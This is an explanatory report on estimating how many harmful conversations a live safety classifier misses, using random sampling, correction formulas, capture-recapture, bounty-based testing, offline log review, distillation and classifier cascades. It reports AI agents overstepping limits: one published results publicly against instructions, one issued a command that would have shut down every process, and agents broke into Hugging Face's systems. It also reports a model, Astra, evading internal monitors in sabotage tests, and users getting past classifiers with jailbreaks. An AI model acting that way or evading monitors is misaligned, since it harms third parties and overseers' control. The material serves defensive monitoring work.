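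The developer could instead sort by the production classifier's scores, which are already computed. But that would put the production classifier's confident misses in the group that people read least. If the budget allows, it makes sense to sample heavily wherever either classifier's score is high.

### When a sample contains no misses

If people read *n* random conversations and find nothing harmful, the true share may still be above zero. The "rule of three" gives an upper limit. If the share of misses is *p*, the chance of finding none is (1 − p)^n. Setting that chance to 5% gives

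p ≈ 3 / n

If the developer checks 3,000 random passed conversations and finds none harmful, it can say with 95% confidence that at most 0.1% of passed conversations are harmful. With 994,205 passed conversations, that limit still allows 994 misses, about five times the true number. Lowering the limit to 200 misses would require checking about 14,900 conversations and finding none harmful.

The rule assumes that every conversation had the same chance of selection, so in the three-group design it applies to each group separately. If reviewers find no misses among the 6,261 low-scoring conversations, that group could still contain as many as 450.

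The same rule can set an upper limit on a classifier's recall. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studied an automated quality check on a chatbot that takes food and drink orders. The check passed all 100 conversations in one test batch, but people who read the transcripts confirmed 23 distinct defects. Since the check caught 0 of 23, its recall was at most about 13%. This limit is rough because the rule treats defects as independent, and defects in one chatbot may share causes.

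### How Pinterest and OpenAI measure rare content

Large platforms face the same sampling problem, and some now use language models to label the samples. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that Pinterest has run daily for more than a year. It measures the share of views that went to content that broke a given policy. Removed content gets no more views, so the figure roughly reflects views of content that moderation missed, plus views of other content before it was removed.

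Each day the system draws a sample in which an item's chance of selection is proportional to

views^ν × (score^γ + ε)

The score is a risk estimate from Pinterest's existing safety models. The exponents ν and γ control how much views and scores matter, and in production both are 1. The small constant ε keeps every item's chance above zero, and items without a score get a typical value, such as the day's median. A language model then labels each sampled item from a written policy. The system weights the labels by the inverse of the chance *p* that a draw selects the item:

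prevalence = sum of (views × label / p) / sum of (views / p)

The label is 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise. The score affects only which items enter the sample, so a poor score makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it. In a simulation with badly degraded scores, Dobi and colleagues found that the bias was below 0.3% of the true value, but the confidence intervals were 63% wider.

Across three policy areas, using the scores raised the share of violations in the sample by factors of 6.0, 10.8 and 11.4, compared with sampling by views alone. But relying too heavily on the score can make the estimate less precise. In the simulation, where about 0.5% of views went to violating content, raising γ from 0 to 1 narrowed the confidence interval by about 46%. With γ at 4, a fifth of the sampled items were violations, but the interval was 2.9 times as wide as with γ at 1, because a few items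 with a tiny chance of selection and a very large weight dominated the result. Similarly, if ε is very small, the sample will almost never include a confident miss, and when it does, that one item can distort the day's estimate.

Labelling errors matter more as violations become rarer. If 0.1% of views go to violating content and the labelling model has a false-positive rate of 0.1% and a recall of 90%, about half of its positive labels are wrong, and the measured prevalence is about 0.19%. Dobi and colleagues therefore write the model's instructions mainly to reduce false positives. They also check its labels against the majority vote of three people before launching a metric, and send a random part of each sample to human reviewers afterwards.

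The choice of labelling model can also change the result. In one policy area, Gemini 3.1 Pro's recall was 4 points higher than a single trained reviewer's, while Claude Opus 4.6's was 14 points lower. If Pinterest switched from one model to the other without rechecking, the measured prevalence could change even if the content on the platform did not.

The method requires a lot of labeling, even when the labeling is automated. Pinterest labels between 10,000 and 100,000 items a day per policy, which lets it detect a weekly change of about 5% to 6.5% relative to the average. It keeps the absolute levels confidential, so outsiders can't tell how its traffic compares with the 0.1% in the example.

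OpenAI does give absolute figures, though for a different kind of content. Its *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* estimates how often users show signs of serious distress. According to EMARKETER's *New mental health safeguards for ChatGPT are working, OpenAI says*, the estimates were 0.15% of users a week for explicit indicators of possible suicidal planning or intent, and 0.07% for possible signs of psychosis or mania. OpenAI warns that small differences in measurement can change such numbers significantly and that its estimates may change materially. For example, if a method wrongly counted 0.05% of users, a third of a measured 0.15% would be false.

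In the million-conversation example, a language model could label the 9,779 sampled conversations, but people would have to check its positive labels. With a false-positive rate of 0.5%, it would wrongly label about 31 conversations in the low-scoring group as harmful. Each has a weight of 150, so together they would add about 4,700 false misses to the estimate. Checking all the positive labels takes only a few hours. People also need to read a random sample of the conversations the model labelled safe, to estimate how many harmful ones it mislabelled. The labelling model shouldn't be the offline classifier, because that classifier has already passed everything in the low-scoring group.

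### Correcting for the offline classifier's errors

If the developer knows how often the offline classifier errs, it may seem possible to calculate the number of misses from the number of flags, without reading any. Two sources of flags add up to the total: real misses that the classifier catches and harmless conversations that it flags by mistake. If θ is the share of passed conversations that are harmful, r the classifier's recall on them and f its false-positive rate, then

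share flagged = r × θ + f × (1 − θ)

Solving for θ gives the Rogan-Gladen formula, named after two epidemiologists who published it in 1978 for screening tests:

θ = (share flagged − f) / (r − f)

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) apply it to language models that grade other models' answers. Both estimate r and f from a calibration set of human-labeled items.

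In the example, the offline classifier flags 5,090 of 994,205 conversations, or 0.512%. With r = 60% and f = 0.5%, the formula gives θ = 0.0201%, which is 200 misses, the correct answer. But it's extremely sensitive to f:

| Assumed false-positive rate | Estimated misses |
| --- | --- |
| 0.45% | 1,035 |
| 0.49% | 367 |
| 0.50% | 200 |
| 0.51% | 33 |
| 0.55% | below zero |

An error of 0.05 percentage points raises the estimate fivefold or makes it negative. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which uses the formula to estimate how often reviewers of scientific papers make similar comments, sets negative results to zero. Its calibration set contains 94 dissimilar pairs, of which the model misjudged three. The false-positive rate is therefore estimated at 3.2%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1% to 9%. That may be precise enough for estimating something common,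 but it would be far too imprecise for misses that make up 0.02% of the traffic.

Even a much larger calibration set doesn't make the estimate precise enough. With 10,000 labelled harmless conversations, the standard error of f is about 0.07 percentage points, which gives the estimated number of misses a standard error of about 1,180. Reducing that to 50 would take about 5.6 million labelled conversations, more than five times as many as the product handled.

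Dobi and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for rare policies, where uncertainty about the false-positive rate dominates. They normally report uncorrected figures and consider the correction once the false-positive rate reaches about a tenth of the measured prevalence. In the example, the false-positive rate is 98% of the share flagged, so the estimate badly needs correcting, but the correction is far too unstable to use.

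Having people review the offline classifier's flags avoids most of this difficulty, because they can exclude the false alarms. If they confirm 120 of the production classifier's misses, and the offline classifier catches 60% of such misses, the estimated total is 120 / 0.60 = 200 misses. This calculation requires the offline classifier's recall on those misses, which is usually lower than its overall recall because the two classifiers' errors overlap. Using the overall recall of 85% would give an estimate of only 141.

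*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the Rogan-Gladen correction becomes unstable when r − f is small, and considers a method called PPI++ as an alternative. It starts from the human labels and uses the classifier only to adjust them:

estimate = harmful share in the human sample + λ × (share flagged in all traffic − share flagged in the human sample)

If the human sample happens to contain too few flagged conversations, the second term raises the estimate. The factor λ depends on how closely the flags follow the human labels, and is near zero for a useless classifier. This makes PPI++ much safer than the Rogan-Gladen formula, but PPI++ helps little when precision is so low. With a random 1% sample, it would reduce the standard error in the example from about 141 misses to 140. Using the scores to choose which conversations to read, as in the three-group design,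 reduced the standard error to 77.

The Rogan-Gladen formula also can't reveal a fault in how the developer connects the classifier to the product. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, the quality check reported no failures, so the formula would have had nothing to correct. The language model behind the check had flagged suspected defects in 125 of 220 conversations, but these flags had no effect because the check failed a conversation only if the chatbot crashed, gave no response or violated a fixed rule.

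### Comparing what the two classifiers find

Capture-recapture estimates how many harmful items both classifiers miss from the overlap between the items each one catches. Biologists use it to count fish. They catch some, mark them and release them, then check what share of a second catch is marked. If a tenth of the second catch is marked, the first catch was probably about a tenth of the population.

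The production classifier's finds play the part of the first catch and the offline classifier's the second. The developer has to run the offline classifier on blocked conversations too, which ordinary log review doesn't do, and people have to remove the false alarms. In the example, the production classifier flags 800 harmful conversations, the offline classifier 850, and both flag 730:

estimated total = 800 × 850 / 730 = 932

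Together the classifiers found 800 + 850 − 730 = 920, so the estimate leaves 12 shared misses. The true number is 80.

The method goes wrong because it treats the offline classifier's finds as a fair sample of all harmful conversations. The production classifier caught 730 of those 850 finds, so the method estimates its recall at 86%. Its real recall is 80%. The estimate is too high because the two classifiers' errors are correlated, which makes their finds overlap more than they would by chance. *Estimating Omissions from Searches* (2012), which derives estimates of what two independent searchers have both missed, also warns that if some items are much harder to find than others, both searchers will seem to have found most of the items. With two safety classifiers, it's reasonable to treat the estimated number of harmful conversations both missed as a lower limit, though 12 is a weak lower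 limit when the true number is 80.

False alarms have the opposite effect and make the estimate too high. *A Data Quality Metric (DQM)* (2016) gives an example in which several workers look for 100 duplicate records among 1,000 candidates. Without false alarms, the workers find 83 duplicates, and a related formula estimates that about 17 remain, which is almost correct. If the workers also wrongly mark 1% of the clean records, the estimated total number of duplicates is more than 30% too high. This happens because the formula estimates more undiscovered errors when more records are marked by only one worker, and false alarms often come from only one worker.

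The effect is far stronger in the million-conversation example. The production classifier raises 4,995 false alarms, and the offline classifier would raise as many over the full traffic. If the two sets of false alarms were independent, they would share only about 25 conversations. Without human review, the formula would give 5,795 × 5,845 / 755, or nearly 45,000 harmful conversations instead of 1,000.

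Making the second catch a random sample solves the problem of correlated errors. *Tailoring Capture-Recapture Methods to Estimate Registry-Based Case Counts* (2022) uses this design to count cases of a disease. The first list comes from ordinary surveillance, which concentrates on people at high risk, and the second comes from accurately diagnosing a random sample. A case that surveillance missed is as likely to be in the sample as any other, so dividing the number of newly found cases by the sampling rate estimates all the missed ones. For a safety classifier, finding about two misses in a 1% sample gives an estimate of about 200. This is the same method as the random sample described earlier, so it has the same large standard error.

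### Testing a monitor on known attacks

A developer can also measure an offline classifier's recall on conversations it already knows are harmful. In its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report*, Anthropic says it will run its monitoring classifiers on the systems it uses for its bug bounty, to assess how well they identify users who bypass its defences. Ordinary traffic contains very few such users, whereas bounty participants are trying to get past the classifiers.

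According to Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report, the bounty had averaged more than 100 active participants a month since May 2025. Anthropic gives approved participants eight harmful biological questions that its classifiers should block, and free access to a separate version of the model. An automated grader judges whether the answers they obtain are informative. An attempt that produces an informative answer is a known miss by the production classifier. The developer can run the offline classifier on these misses and count how many it flags. If it flags all 60 in a set of 60 independent misses, the rule of three gives 95% confidence that its recall on such attacks is at least 95%.

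That figure wouldn't carry over to the whole product. The participants are skilled, they all ask the same eight questions, and their repeated attempts may make them easier to spot than a user who succeeds once. The test also doesn't estimate prevalence or false alarms on ordinary traffic.

Bounty attempts don't even cover every way of attacking those eight questions. In October 2026, Anthropic reported on an automated system that looks for attacks on its biological weapons classifiers. The system beat the best human submissions in 23 of 24 combinations of eight questions and three generations of classifiers, and matched them in the other. It took one or two days, while the bounties took weeks or months. A monitor that catches every bounty submission could therefore still miss stronger attacks. But an automated system can supply many more known positives for testing.

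In *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), Anthropic expected offline monitoring to show how often users got past the live classifiers and how often those classifiers raised false alarms. By February 2026, it had "de-emphasized" this monitoring for biological and chemical risks because it hadn't proved actionable enough to prioritise. A review queue with a precision of 2.4% would be one possible reason. In August 2026, Anthropic announced an expansion of offline monitoring in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, but for AI agents it uses internally.

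Known positives can also show whether a classifier is running at all. Anthropic regularly sends identical test prompts to its own platform and two cloud providers to check that each blocks the same content. These tests only help on the platforms they cover. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the blocking classifiers didn't run on any traffic through Anthropic's human feedback platforms from May 2025 to April 2026. About 50,000 people generated about 133 million exchanges there. *AI AgentSecurity & Supply Chain* (2026), a secondary account, attributes the failure to a setting meant for internal testing, which turned off the classifier's logging as well as its blocking. A miss rate estimated from the main product's logs would not have covered this traffic.

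According to the same account, Anthropic later used Claude Sonnet 5 to scan the retained conversations, and people read 62 flagged ones that didn't come from deliberate testing. They found no misuse that gave an attacker practical help. This is reassuring about the flagged conversations, but it remains uncertain how many harmful ones the scan missed. If people also read 3,000 random exchanges from the rest and found no harm, then by the rule of three, up to 0.1% of the unflagged exchanges could still be harmful, or about 133,000 if the logs were complete.

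## What a late detection can still achieve

When an offline classifier finds a response in the logs that the production classifier missed, the user already has it. According to the fifth premise, detecting it late is still useful, though how useful depends on how the harm unfolds. A developer can interrupt a project that needs weeks of help, but can't take back a home address that the user has already read. Detecting the address late can still protect other people if the developer uses the miss to improve the production classifier.

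### How long the developer has

| Developer acts after | A response reveals a private person's address | A user needs weeks of help with a weapon | An AI agent publishes a confidential file |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Seconds | Cuts off the response, perhaps too late | Withholds nearly all of the help | Stops the agent before its next step |
| Hours | Warns the person at risk | Closes the account early in the project | Removes the file, though others may have copied it |
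| Days | Warns the person, if nothing has happened yet | Withholds whatever the user hasn't yet received | Replaces any exposed passwords and tries to prevent a repeat |

Delay does the least damage when the user needs help over a long period. If a user needs 50 answers and gets one a day, closing the account after 3 days withholds 47, and closing it after 30 days withholds 20. These are upper limits, since the user may open a new account or may have asked the most important questions first.

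Anthropic assumes this kind of harm in its case for its weapons safeguards. But it admits that a non-expert might quickly get a detailed plan from the model and then carry it out without further help. It considers this less likely and leaves it out of its main analysis. It believes its safeguards reduce this risk too, but is less sure.

Anthropic also estimated in May 2025 how often a highly effective, publicly known jailbreak would be available. It expected one day in every five to ten, or less. If such jailbreaks appear one at a time, then

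share of days with a working jailbreak = (days to notice it + days to fix it) / days between new jailbreaks

If a new jailbreak appeared every 20 days, Anthropic would have to notice and fix each one within two to four days. Noticing a jailbreak a day sooner helps as much as fixing it a day faster, so there is reason to review logs often, although Anthropic also learns of jailbreaks from its bug bounty and from firms that monitor public forums and black markets. A user who needs months of help would repeatedly lose access, but someone who needs only an afternoon of help could wait for a day when a jailbreak works.

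Agents can take irreversible actions even when no user is malicious. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an agent that was told to post its results only to Slack, a workplace messaging service, but published them in a public code repository. OpenAI quickly closed the post, but other participants in the same public contest had already seen it, and six successive record-breaking entries cite it. The results were a harmless technique for training language models, but if the post had contained customer data, closing it would have done little good.

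### Review during delivery

Asynchronous review can take place during a conversation. OpenAI sometimes runs Safety Reasoner, its internal reasoning classifier, while the user is receiving the response, and says it can still intervene if the classifier finds unsafe content. OpenAI doesn't say how quickly it can intervene, or whether it cuts off the response, removes it or acts on the account.

Suppose a chatbot writes 50 tokens a second and the classifier needs three seconds to judge a passage. The user receives another 150 tokens before the product can stop the response. That may be soon enough to interrupt a long set of instructions, but not to withhold an address, which is only about 20 tokens long. OpenAI avoids this delay for image generation and for Sora 2, its video model, by having Safety Reasoner evaluate the output in steps and block unsafe results in real time. Images and videos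 take a while to generate anyway, so users presumably notice the extra wait for these checks less.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the safeguards for GPT-6 Astra, a model capable of advanced cyberattacks. OpenAI relies on the model's refusals, live safety classifiers, and "offline detection and threat disruption" against users who want help with an attack. It has also added classifiers to guard against unauthorised actions by the model itself. These check the model's reasoning and actions while it works and automatically stop suspicious activity. In ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, the user may then be able to review the action before the agent continues. If a developer is using the model through OpenAI's API, the task stops.

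According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), this monitoring covers all of the released model's tool use, at "significant compute cost". A few seconds' delay probably matters less to someone whose agent will work for an hour than to someone waiting for a chatbot's answer, and an agent can do more damage before anyone reviews the logs. So it makes sense to spend compute on monitoring agents live, even where a developer would only review logs of ordinary chat.

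OpenAI explained in July 2026 that an agent can take a series of steps that each look acceptable but together lead to something nobody would have approved. It therefore built a monitor that examines the whole sequence and can pause the session. The monitor can still be late, because it gains evidence as the agent does more. A developer can limit the damage by making the agent wait for the monitor's verdict before it publishes, deletes or pays for anything, and letting it take reversible steps while the monitor checks them.

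OpenAI tested the new monitor by rerunning a small set of tasks on which the agent had previously misbehaved. The monitor caught considerably more of the misbehaviour than the earlier safeguards had, and OpenAI rated everything it missed as low severity. One missed action was a command to shut down every process the agent had permission to shut down on the machine. It did no damage because it timed out, so the low rating may be partly due to luck. The agent didn't necessarily repeat its earlier behaviour in the reruns, and OpenAI gives no counts.

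OpenAI warns that this kind of monitoring may also slow or stop legitimate work, including long tasks that have little to do with security. It found that Astra could sometimes evade the company's internal monitors when testers told it to carry out certain kinds of sabotage. Those tests were adversarial, and OpenAI reports that Astra breaks security restrictions less often than its predecessor. Still, the results are a reason to keep reviewing agents' records afterwards, when a reviewer can compare what an agent did with what the user asked for.

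### Offline monitoring and its limits

In its account of the safeguards for Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, Anthropic says its offline monitors perform better than its live classifiers because they have fewer limits on time and computing power, but they don't let the company intervene right away in a specific case. Anthropic planned to use them to measure breaches and false positives, and also to find new jailbreaks to train against.

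Measuring false positives can reduce misses indirectly. If the offline classifier helps a developer identify harmless conversations that the production classifier blocks, the developer can retrain the production classifier to allow them. The developer can then lower the production threshold until the false-positive rate returns to its previous level, and the classifier will catch more harmful content. This works even if the offline classifier finds no misses, but the developer has to run it on blocked conversations as well as on those that passed.

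Monitoring after the fact also matters where live classifiers don't block anything. Anthropic exempts some customers from certain classifier actions, for example because they do legitimate research that the classifiers would block. It vets these customers first, monitors their use, and reserves the right to turn the live classifiers back on if it suspects misuse.

Offline monitoring only works on records that still exist. Anthropic says its monitoring is "subject to retention and privacy constraints", but doesn't say how long it keeps conversations. The retention period matters most for harms that develop slowly. Suppose a user has one harmful conversation a week, the production classifier misses all of them, and the offline classifier catches 60% of such misses. If the developer reviews only users with at least three flags and has 20 weeks of logs, it's almost certain to notice this user.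 If it deletes conversations after four weeks, its chance of noticing the user at any given time is only about 48%, even if the classifier's errors are independent.

The developer could delete the text after four weeks but keep a record of the flags. The flags would then add up over time, though reviewers could confirm only the most recent ones, whose text still exists. A flag linked to a person is also sensitive information, especially when most flags are false alarms. Short retention also prevents a developer from running an improved classifier on old conversations. For example, if the March logs are gone, the developer can't use a classifier trained in June to find out who used a particular attack in March.

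There are also reasons to keep some records longer. Anthropic's safety policy mentions referral to law enforcement as a possible response to a breach, along with "any necessary retention of logs" for that purpose. A reasonable compromise might be to delete most conversations quickly and keep the few that reviewers confirm as harmful.

### From a find to a fix

A developer should have a person confirm each flag before acting on it. In the million-conversation example, reading all 5,090 flags took about 170 hours. One reviewer reading for six hours a day would need 28 working days, so the last flags in the queue would wait more than a month. Five reviewers would need about six days. The classifier's running time is negligible by comparison. The developer can reduce the most harmful delays by reviewing the most serious categories and users with several flags first.

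Once someone has confirmed a detection, the developer can suspend the account or take a milder step. For accounts it considers higher risk, OpenAI has Astra refuse a broader range of risky cyber requests, and its monitoring systems consider more context. This is a sensible response when a detection isn't certain, because a user flagged by mistake gets some extra refusals instead of losing the account. It also means a detection that came too late for one conversation can affect how the product handles the user's next request.

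The developer can then search for similar conversations from the same user and from others. Unlike rerunning the offline classifier, this search can find harmful conversations that both classifiers missed. In the Bluesky study, the unlabelled posts that most resembled moderated ones were about 13 times as likely to be unsafe as random posts. People still have to read the results, but they waste much less time than they would reading a random sample.

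Confirmed detections can also become training data for the production classifier. Because a handful of examples isn't much to train on, Anthropic has a language model write many variations of a reported attack and trains the classifier on those. To test this, Anthropic took about 16,000 prompts from earlier attempts to break its safeguards and split them in half by date. It trained a classifier on variations of the earlier prompts and tested it on the later ones. The attack success rate fell from 11% to 0.53%, which would be a drop from roughly 880 successful attacks to 42 among the 8,000 or so later prompts.

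Splitting the prompts by date makes this a better test than a random split, which would let the classifier learn from attacks made after the ones it is tested on. But all the prompts came from the same study, so people may have kept using similar methods throughout. Anthropic says elsewhere that the technique also works on unfamiliar attacks, but less well. The test also starts from attacks that Anthropic already knew about, so it doesn't show how long log review would take to find them.

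Creating the new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes, and evaluating it took another one to two hours. Anthropic warns that deployment could add delays, sometimes of days. Its response plan allows 1 to 10 days for adjusting the classifiers, and weeks or months for attacks that require a new kind of defence. How quickly Anthropic acts depends partly on whether the attack is publicly known, how well the attack works and how much the fix would inconvenience legitimate users.

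The fix raised the false-positive rate on a set of graduate-level biology questions from 17.9% to 21.5%, or 36 more harmless questions blocked in every thousand. Anthropic thinks it could probably prevent this by adding harmless questions on advanced biology to the training data. The same problem can arise whenever a developer trains a classifier on its misses alone. If all the new examples are harmful and most of them mention viruses, the classifier may start blocking harmless questions about viruses too.

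The developer should also put some of the confirmed finds into a regression test, which checks that a new version of the classifier still catches old attacks. OpenAI uses such tests to make sure Astra's safeguards still cover jailbreaks from earlier rounds of testing. The test items shouldn't appear in the training data, or the classifier may pass by memorising them. Harmless items that earlier versions wrongly flagged are also worth including.

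Records of past incidents can show whether a safeguard was missing or failed. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI later tested its safeguards retrospectively and believes the ones it used in production at the time would have prevented the attack. If so, the main problem was that the agents ran without those safeguards, and retraining a classifier wouldn't have solved it.

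### Learning from the larger classifier

A developer can use distillation to train the production classifier on the offline classifier's verdicts, without waiting for the offline classifier to catch individual misses. This can improve the small model without making it slower. Fedorov and colleagues report that distillation gave the compressed version of Llama Guard 3-1B an F1 score 1.3 percentage points higher on internal test data than ordinary fine-tuning did. Their paper is inconsistent about which model was the teacher, naming Llama Guard 2-8B in the introduction and Llama Guard 3-8B in the description of the method. If the gain applies to the English test, it is more than enough to explain the compressed model's small lead over the standard 1B model on that test.

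Lee, Seong and colleagues (2024), in *HarmAug*, distilled Llama Guard 3-8B into a much smaller model with 435 million parameters. For each training example, the student tries to minimise

loss = (1 − λ) × distance from the teacher's verdict + λ × distance from the dataset's label

The first distance is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's. The second is the cross-entropy, which is large when the student gives the labelled answer a low probability. If the teacher's verdict is *t* and the label is *c*, with 1 for harmful and 0 for safe, the loss on a single example is lowest when the student's score is

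(1 − λ) × t + λ × c

Lee and colleagues set λ to 0.5. When the teacher's output and the label match, the student learns to give the same answer. When the teacher classifies an item as safe but its label is harmful, the student's best score for that item is 0.5, which favors neither class. What the student learned from similar items may then determine how it classifies this one.

Much of the training data had no independent label. Lee and colleagues had a language model write 100,000 additional harmful requests. They used each one with a refusal, with a harmful response and on its own, and the teacher model supplied the labels. If the teacher wrongly labeled one of these items safe, nothing in the loss corrected the mistake.

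The student still did better than its teacher on average. The table gives F1 on four test sets:

| | OpenAI Moderation | ToxicChat | HarmBench | WildGuardMix | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Teacher (8 billion parameters) | 0.806 | 0.486 | 0.855 | 0.685 | 0.708 |
| Student without the additional requests | 0.709 | 0.612 | 0.838 | 0.751 | 0.727 |
| Student with the additional requests | 0.724 | 0.628 | 0.833 | 0.758 | 0.736 |

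The student's higher average came from ToxicChat and WildGuardMix. It had trained on other examples from WildGuardMix, which gave it an advantage there. The teacher did better on the other two sets. The additional requests raised the student's average F1 by less than a point but its AUPRC from 0.796 to 0.836, so they mostly helped it rank harmful items above harmless ones. On WildGuardMix, running the student cost about a quarter as much as running the teacher.

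### Errors that pass from teacher to student

Distillation can pass on the teacher's mistakes, but the student doesn't have to learn all of them. In HarmAug, the student scored 14 points higher than its teacher on ToxicChat, which it couldn't have done by copying the teacher perfectly. The dataset's own labels probably explain much of the gain. A developer who trains only on the offline classifier's outputs has no separate labels to correct that classifier's mistakes.

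Another experiment by Lee and colleagues shows how closely a student's judgment can match its teacher's. They trained a language model to write test prompts, rewarding it when a small classifier judged the prompts harmful. The teacher then scored the finished prompts. When the small classifier was the distilled student, it gave the prompts an average reward of 0.83, and the teacher gave them 0.82. With two small classifiers that the teacher hadn't trained, the average reward was 0.84, but the teacher's score was 0.00. These two were older models that detected toxic language or hate speech, so they also had narrower definitions of harm. The experiment concerns items that the student flags, so it doesn't directly measure shared misses.

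Both the student and the teacher did badly on a type of attack that neither had trained on, with an AUPRC below 0.5. The student may not have inherited this weakness from the teacher, because any classifier can fail on something unfamiliar. But log review with the teacher would have missed many of these attacks, so the developer would have needed to learn about them another way, such as through a bug bounty. After training on only 25 examples of the attack, mixed with ordinary data, the student had an AUPRC above 0.9 on it and still scored above 0.8 on WildGuardMix. The same training took twice as long for the teacher, which still did badly on the attack. With so few examples, it's hard to tell whether the student would recognise a variant.

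A student can also differ from its teacher in what it observes. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, the students are probes, very small classifiers that read a chat model's internal activations instead of the text. They trained on scores from a larger classifier. A probe's errors overlapped less with those of a text-reading classifier than two text-reading classifiers' errors overlapped with each other. This is encouraging, but those text-reading classifiers were small and separate from the teacher, so the result doesn't show how much the probes' errors overlapped with the teacher's.

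Training on the offline classifier's verdicts also makes later log review harder to interpret. In the earlier example with 1,000 harmful items, the offline classifier found 120 of the production classifier's 200 misses but missed 70 items that the production classifier caught. If the developer trains the production classifier on confirmed finds, it might learn to catch 90 of the 120. If the developer instead trains it to imitate all of the offline classifier's verdicts, including the wrong ones, it might learn to catch the same 90 but also to pass 30 of the 70 it used to catch.

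| Out of 1,000 harmful items | Before training | Trained on confirmed finds | Trained to imitate all verdicts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Misses that the offline classifier finds | 120 | 30 | 30 |
| Misses that both classifiers share | 80 | 80 | 110 |
| All production misses | 200 | 110 | 140 |
| Share that the offline classifier finds | 60% | 27% | 21% |

Training on confirmed finds reduced the actual number of misses by 45%, and training to imitate all the verdicts reduced it by only 30%. After either kind of training, log review finds 75% fewer misses than before, so a developer who relies on that figure will overestimate the improvement.

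To measure the real improvement, the developer again needs harmful items that the offline classifier didn't select. A second offline classifier that wasn't used in the training can also help, if its errors are different enough. If people find harmful items that both the production classifier and the original offline classifier missed, the developer can use them to retrain the offline classifier too. Otherwise, each new round of training on its detections will improve the production classifier less.

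## Sending doubtful items to the larger classifier before answering

In a cascade, the small classifier checks every item and escalates some to the larger one before the user gets an answer. This can block harmful responses that log review would find only after delivery, and it takes far less compute than running the larger classifier on all traffic. But items that aren't escalated never reach the larger classifier, so the developer still has to check some of them offline.

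### Cost and recall

The average cost of classifying an item is

average cost = cost of the small classifier + share escalated × cost of the larger classifier

In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues use this formula and count only harmless items in the escalated share, because they assume harmful ones make up a negligible part of real traffic. A 27-billion-parameter classifier uses about 27 times as much compute per token as a 1-billion-parameter one. If the small classifier escalates 5% of traffic, the two together use an average of 1 + 0.05 × 27 = 2.35 times as much compute as the small one alone. Running the small classifier live and the larger one on everything the small one passed would use nearly 28 times as much compute as the small one alone.

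Only a minority of users wait for the larger classifier. If the small classifier takes 20 milliseconds, the larger one takes 300, and 5% of items go through both, then those items take 320 milliseconds and the other 95% take 20.

If the product blocks an item only when the larger classifier flags it, then

cascade recall = share of harmful items escalated × larger classifier's recall on those items

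Take the earlier example of 1,000 harmful items, of which the small classifier flags 800 and the larger one would flag 850. Suppose the developer adds a second, lower threshold and escalates everything that scores above it:

| Small classifier's score | Harmful items | Items the larger classifier would flag |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Above the usual threshold | 800 | 730 |
| Between the two thresholds | 120 | 80 |
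| Below the lower threshold | 80 | 40 |
| Total | 1,000 | 850 |

The small classifier escalates 920 items and the larger one flags 810 of them, so the cascade's recall is 0.92 × 0.88, or 81%. That's only one percentage point better than the small classifier alone. The cascade catches 80 items the small classifier would have missed, but it lets through 70 that the small classifier would have blocked.

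The main benefit of this rule is fewer false alarms, since the product blocks a harmless item only if both classifiers flag it. The developer can then lower the larger classifier's threshold to catch more harmful items. Cunningham and colleagues found that a two-stage system sometimes did slightly better than its stronger classifier alone. They think this is because the two models make different errors, so the first stage removes many more of the second's false alarms than of its correct detections.

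Another option is to block everything above the usual threshold immediately and send only the middle group to the larger classifier. This catches 800 + 80 = 880 harmful items, a recall of 88%, and needs fewer calls to the larger classifier, but it keeps all of the small classifier's false alarms.

### Escalating what the small classifier is unsure about

The simplest rule is to escalate items that score close to the threshold. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025) describes a system with three stages: a filter for fixed text patterns, a small classifier that runs on a CPU, and a larger model that runs on a GPU. A stage escalates a prompt if its score is within 0.15 of the threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, a harmful prompt that scores 0.40 gets another check, while one that scores 0.10 goes through. Narrowing the band reduces the number of calls to the largest model but increases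 the number of misses.

*Beyond Linear Probes* (2025) applies the same idea within a single classifier. The classifier first calculates a score that takes little compute, then adds terms that take more compute only while the score remains in an uncertain middle range.

This rule doesn't escalate harmful items that the small classifier confidently scores as safe. Guard models tend to be overconfident, so many of their wrong verdicts may have scores far from the threshold. Widening the band escalates more of these errors, but it also escalates many harmless items, and even a wide band doesn't include a harmful item that scores 0.01.

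*Calibrate-Then-Delegate* (Pona, Kazemi and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a related task, identifying "high-stakes" conversations. A user asks how to damage someone's car, and the chatbot helps. A small classifier confidently labels the conversation low-stakes, while a 27-billion-parameter model correctly labels it high-stakes. The cascade can send about 25 conversations in a batch of 128 to the larger model, and it picks the ones the small classifier is least certain about. This conversation ranks 100th for uncertainty, so it isn't sent.

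Escalating uncertain items can also replace a correct verdict with a wrong one. In another of the paper's examples, the small classifier correctly calls a report on a wrist scan low-stakes. The conversation ranks 24th for uncertainty, so the cascade escalates it, and the larger model wrongly calls it high-stakes. The small model's uncertainty doesn't measure whether the larger model would do better.

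### SafeRoute's trained router

A developer can instead train a router, a small model that predicts when escalation will help. Lee and colleagues did this in *SafeRoute* for Llama Guard 3-1B and 3-8B. They ran both classifiers on labelled training examples and gave each example a new label of 1 if only the 8B model was right and 0 otherwise. Examples that both models got wrong therefore counted as ones to leave with the 1B model, since escalating them would take time without correcting the error.

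The router takes as input the 1B model's final-layer representation of the last token. The 1B model already computes this representation for its own verdict, so the router adds little computation. The router did worse when Lee and colleagues took the input from other layers. When they took it from a separate text model, the router overfitted the training examples and did badly on new ones. This suggests that the final layer contains information about when the 1B model is likely to be wrong, beyond what the model's score shows.

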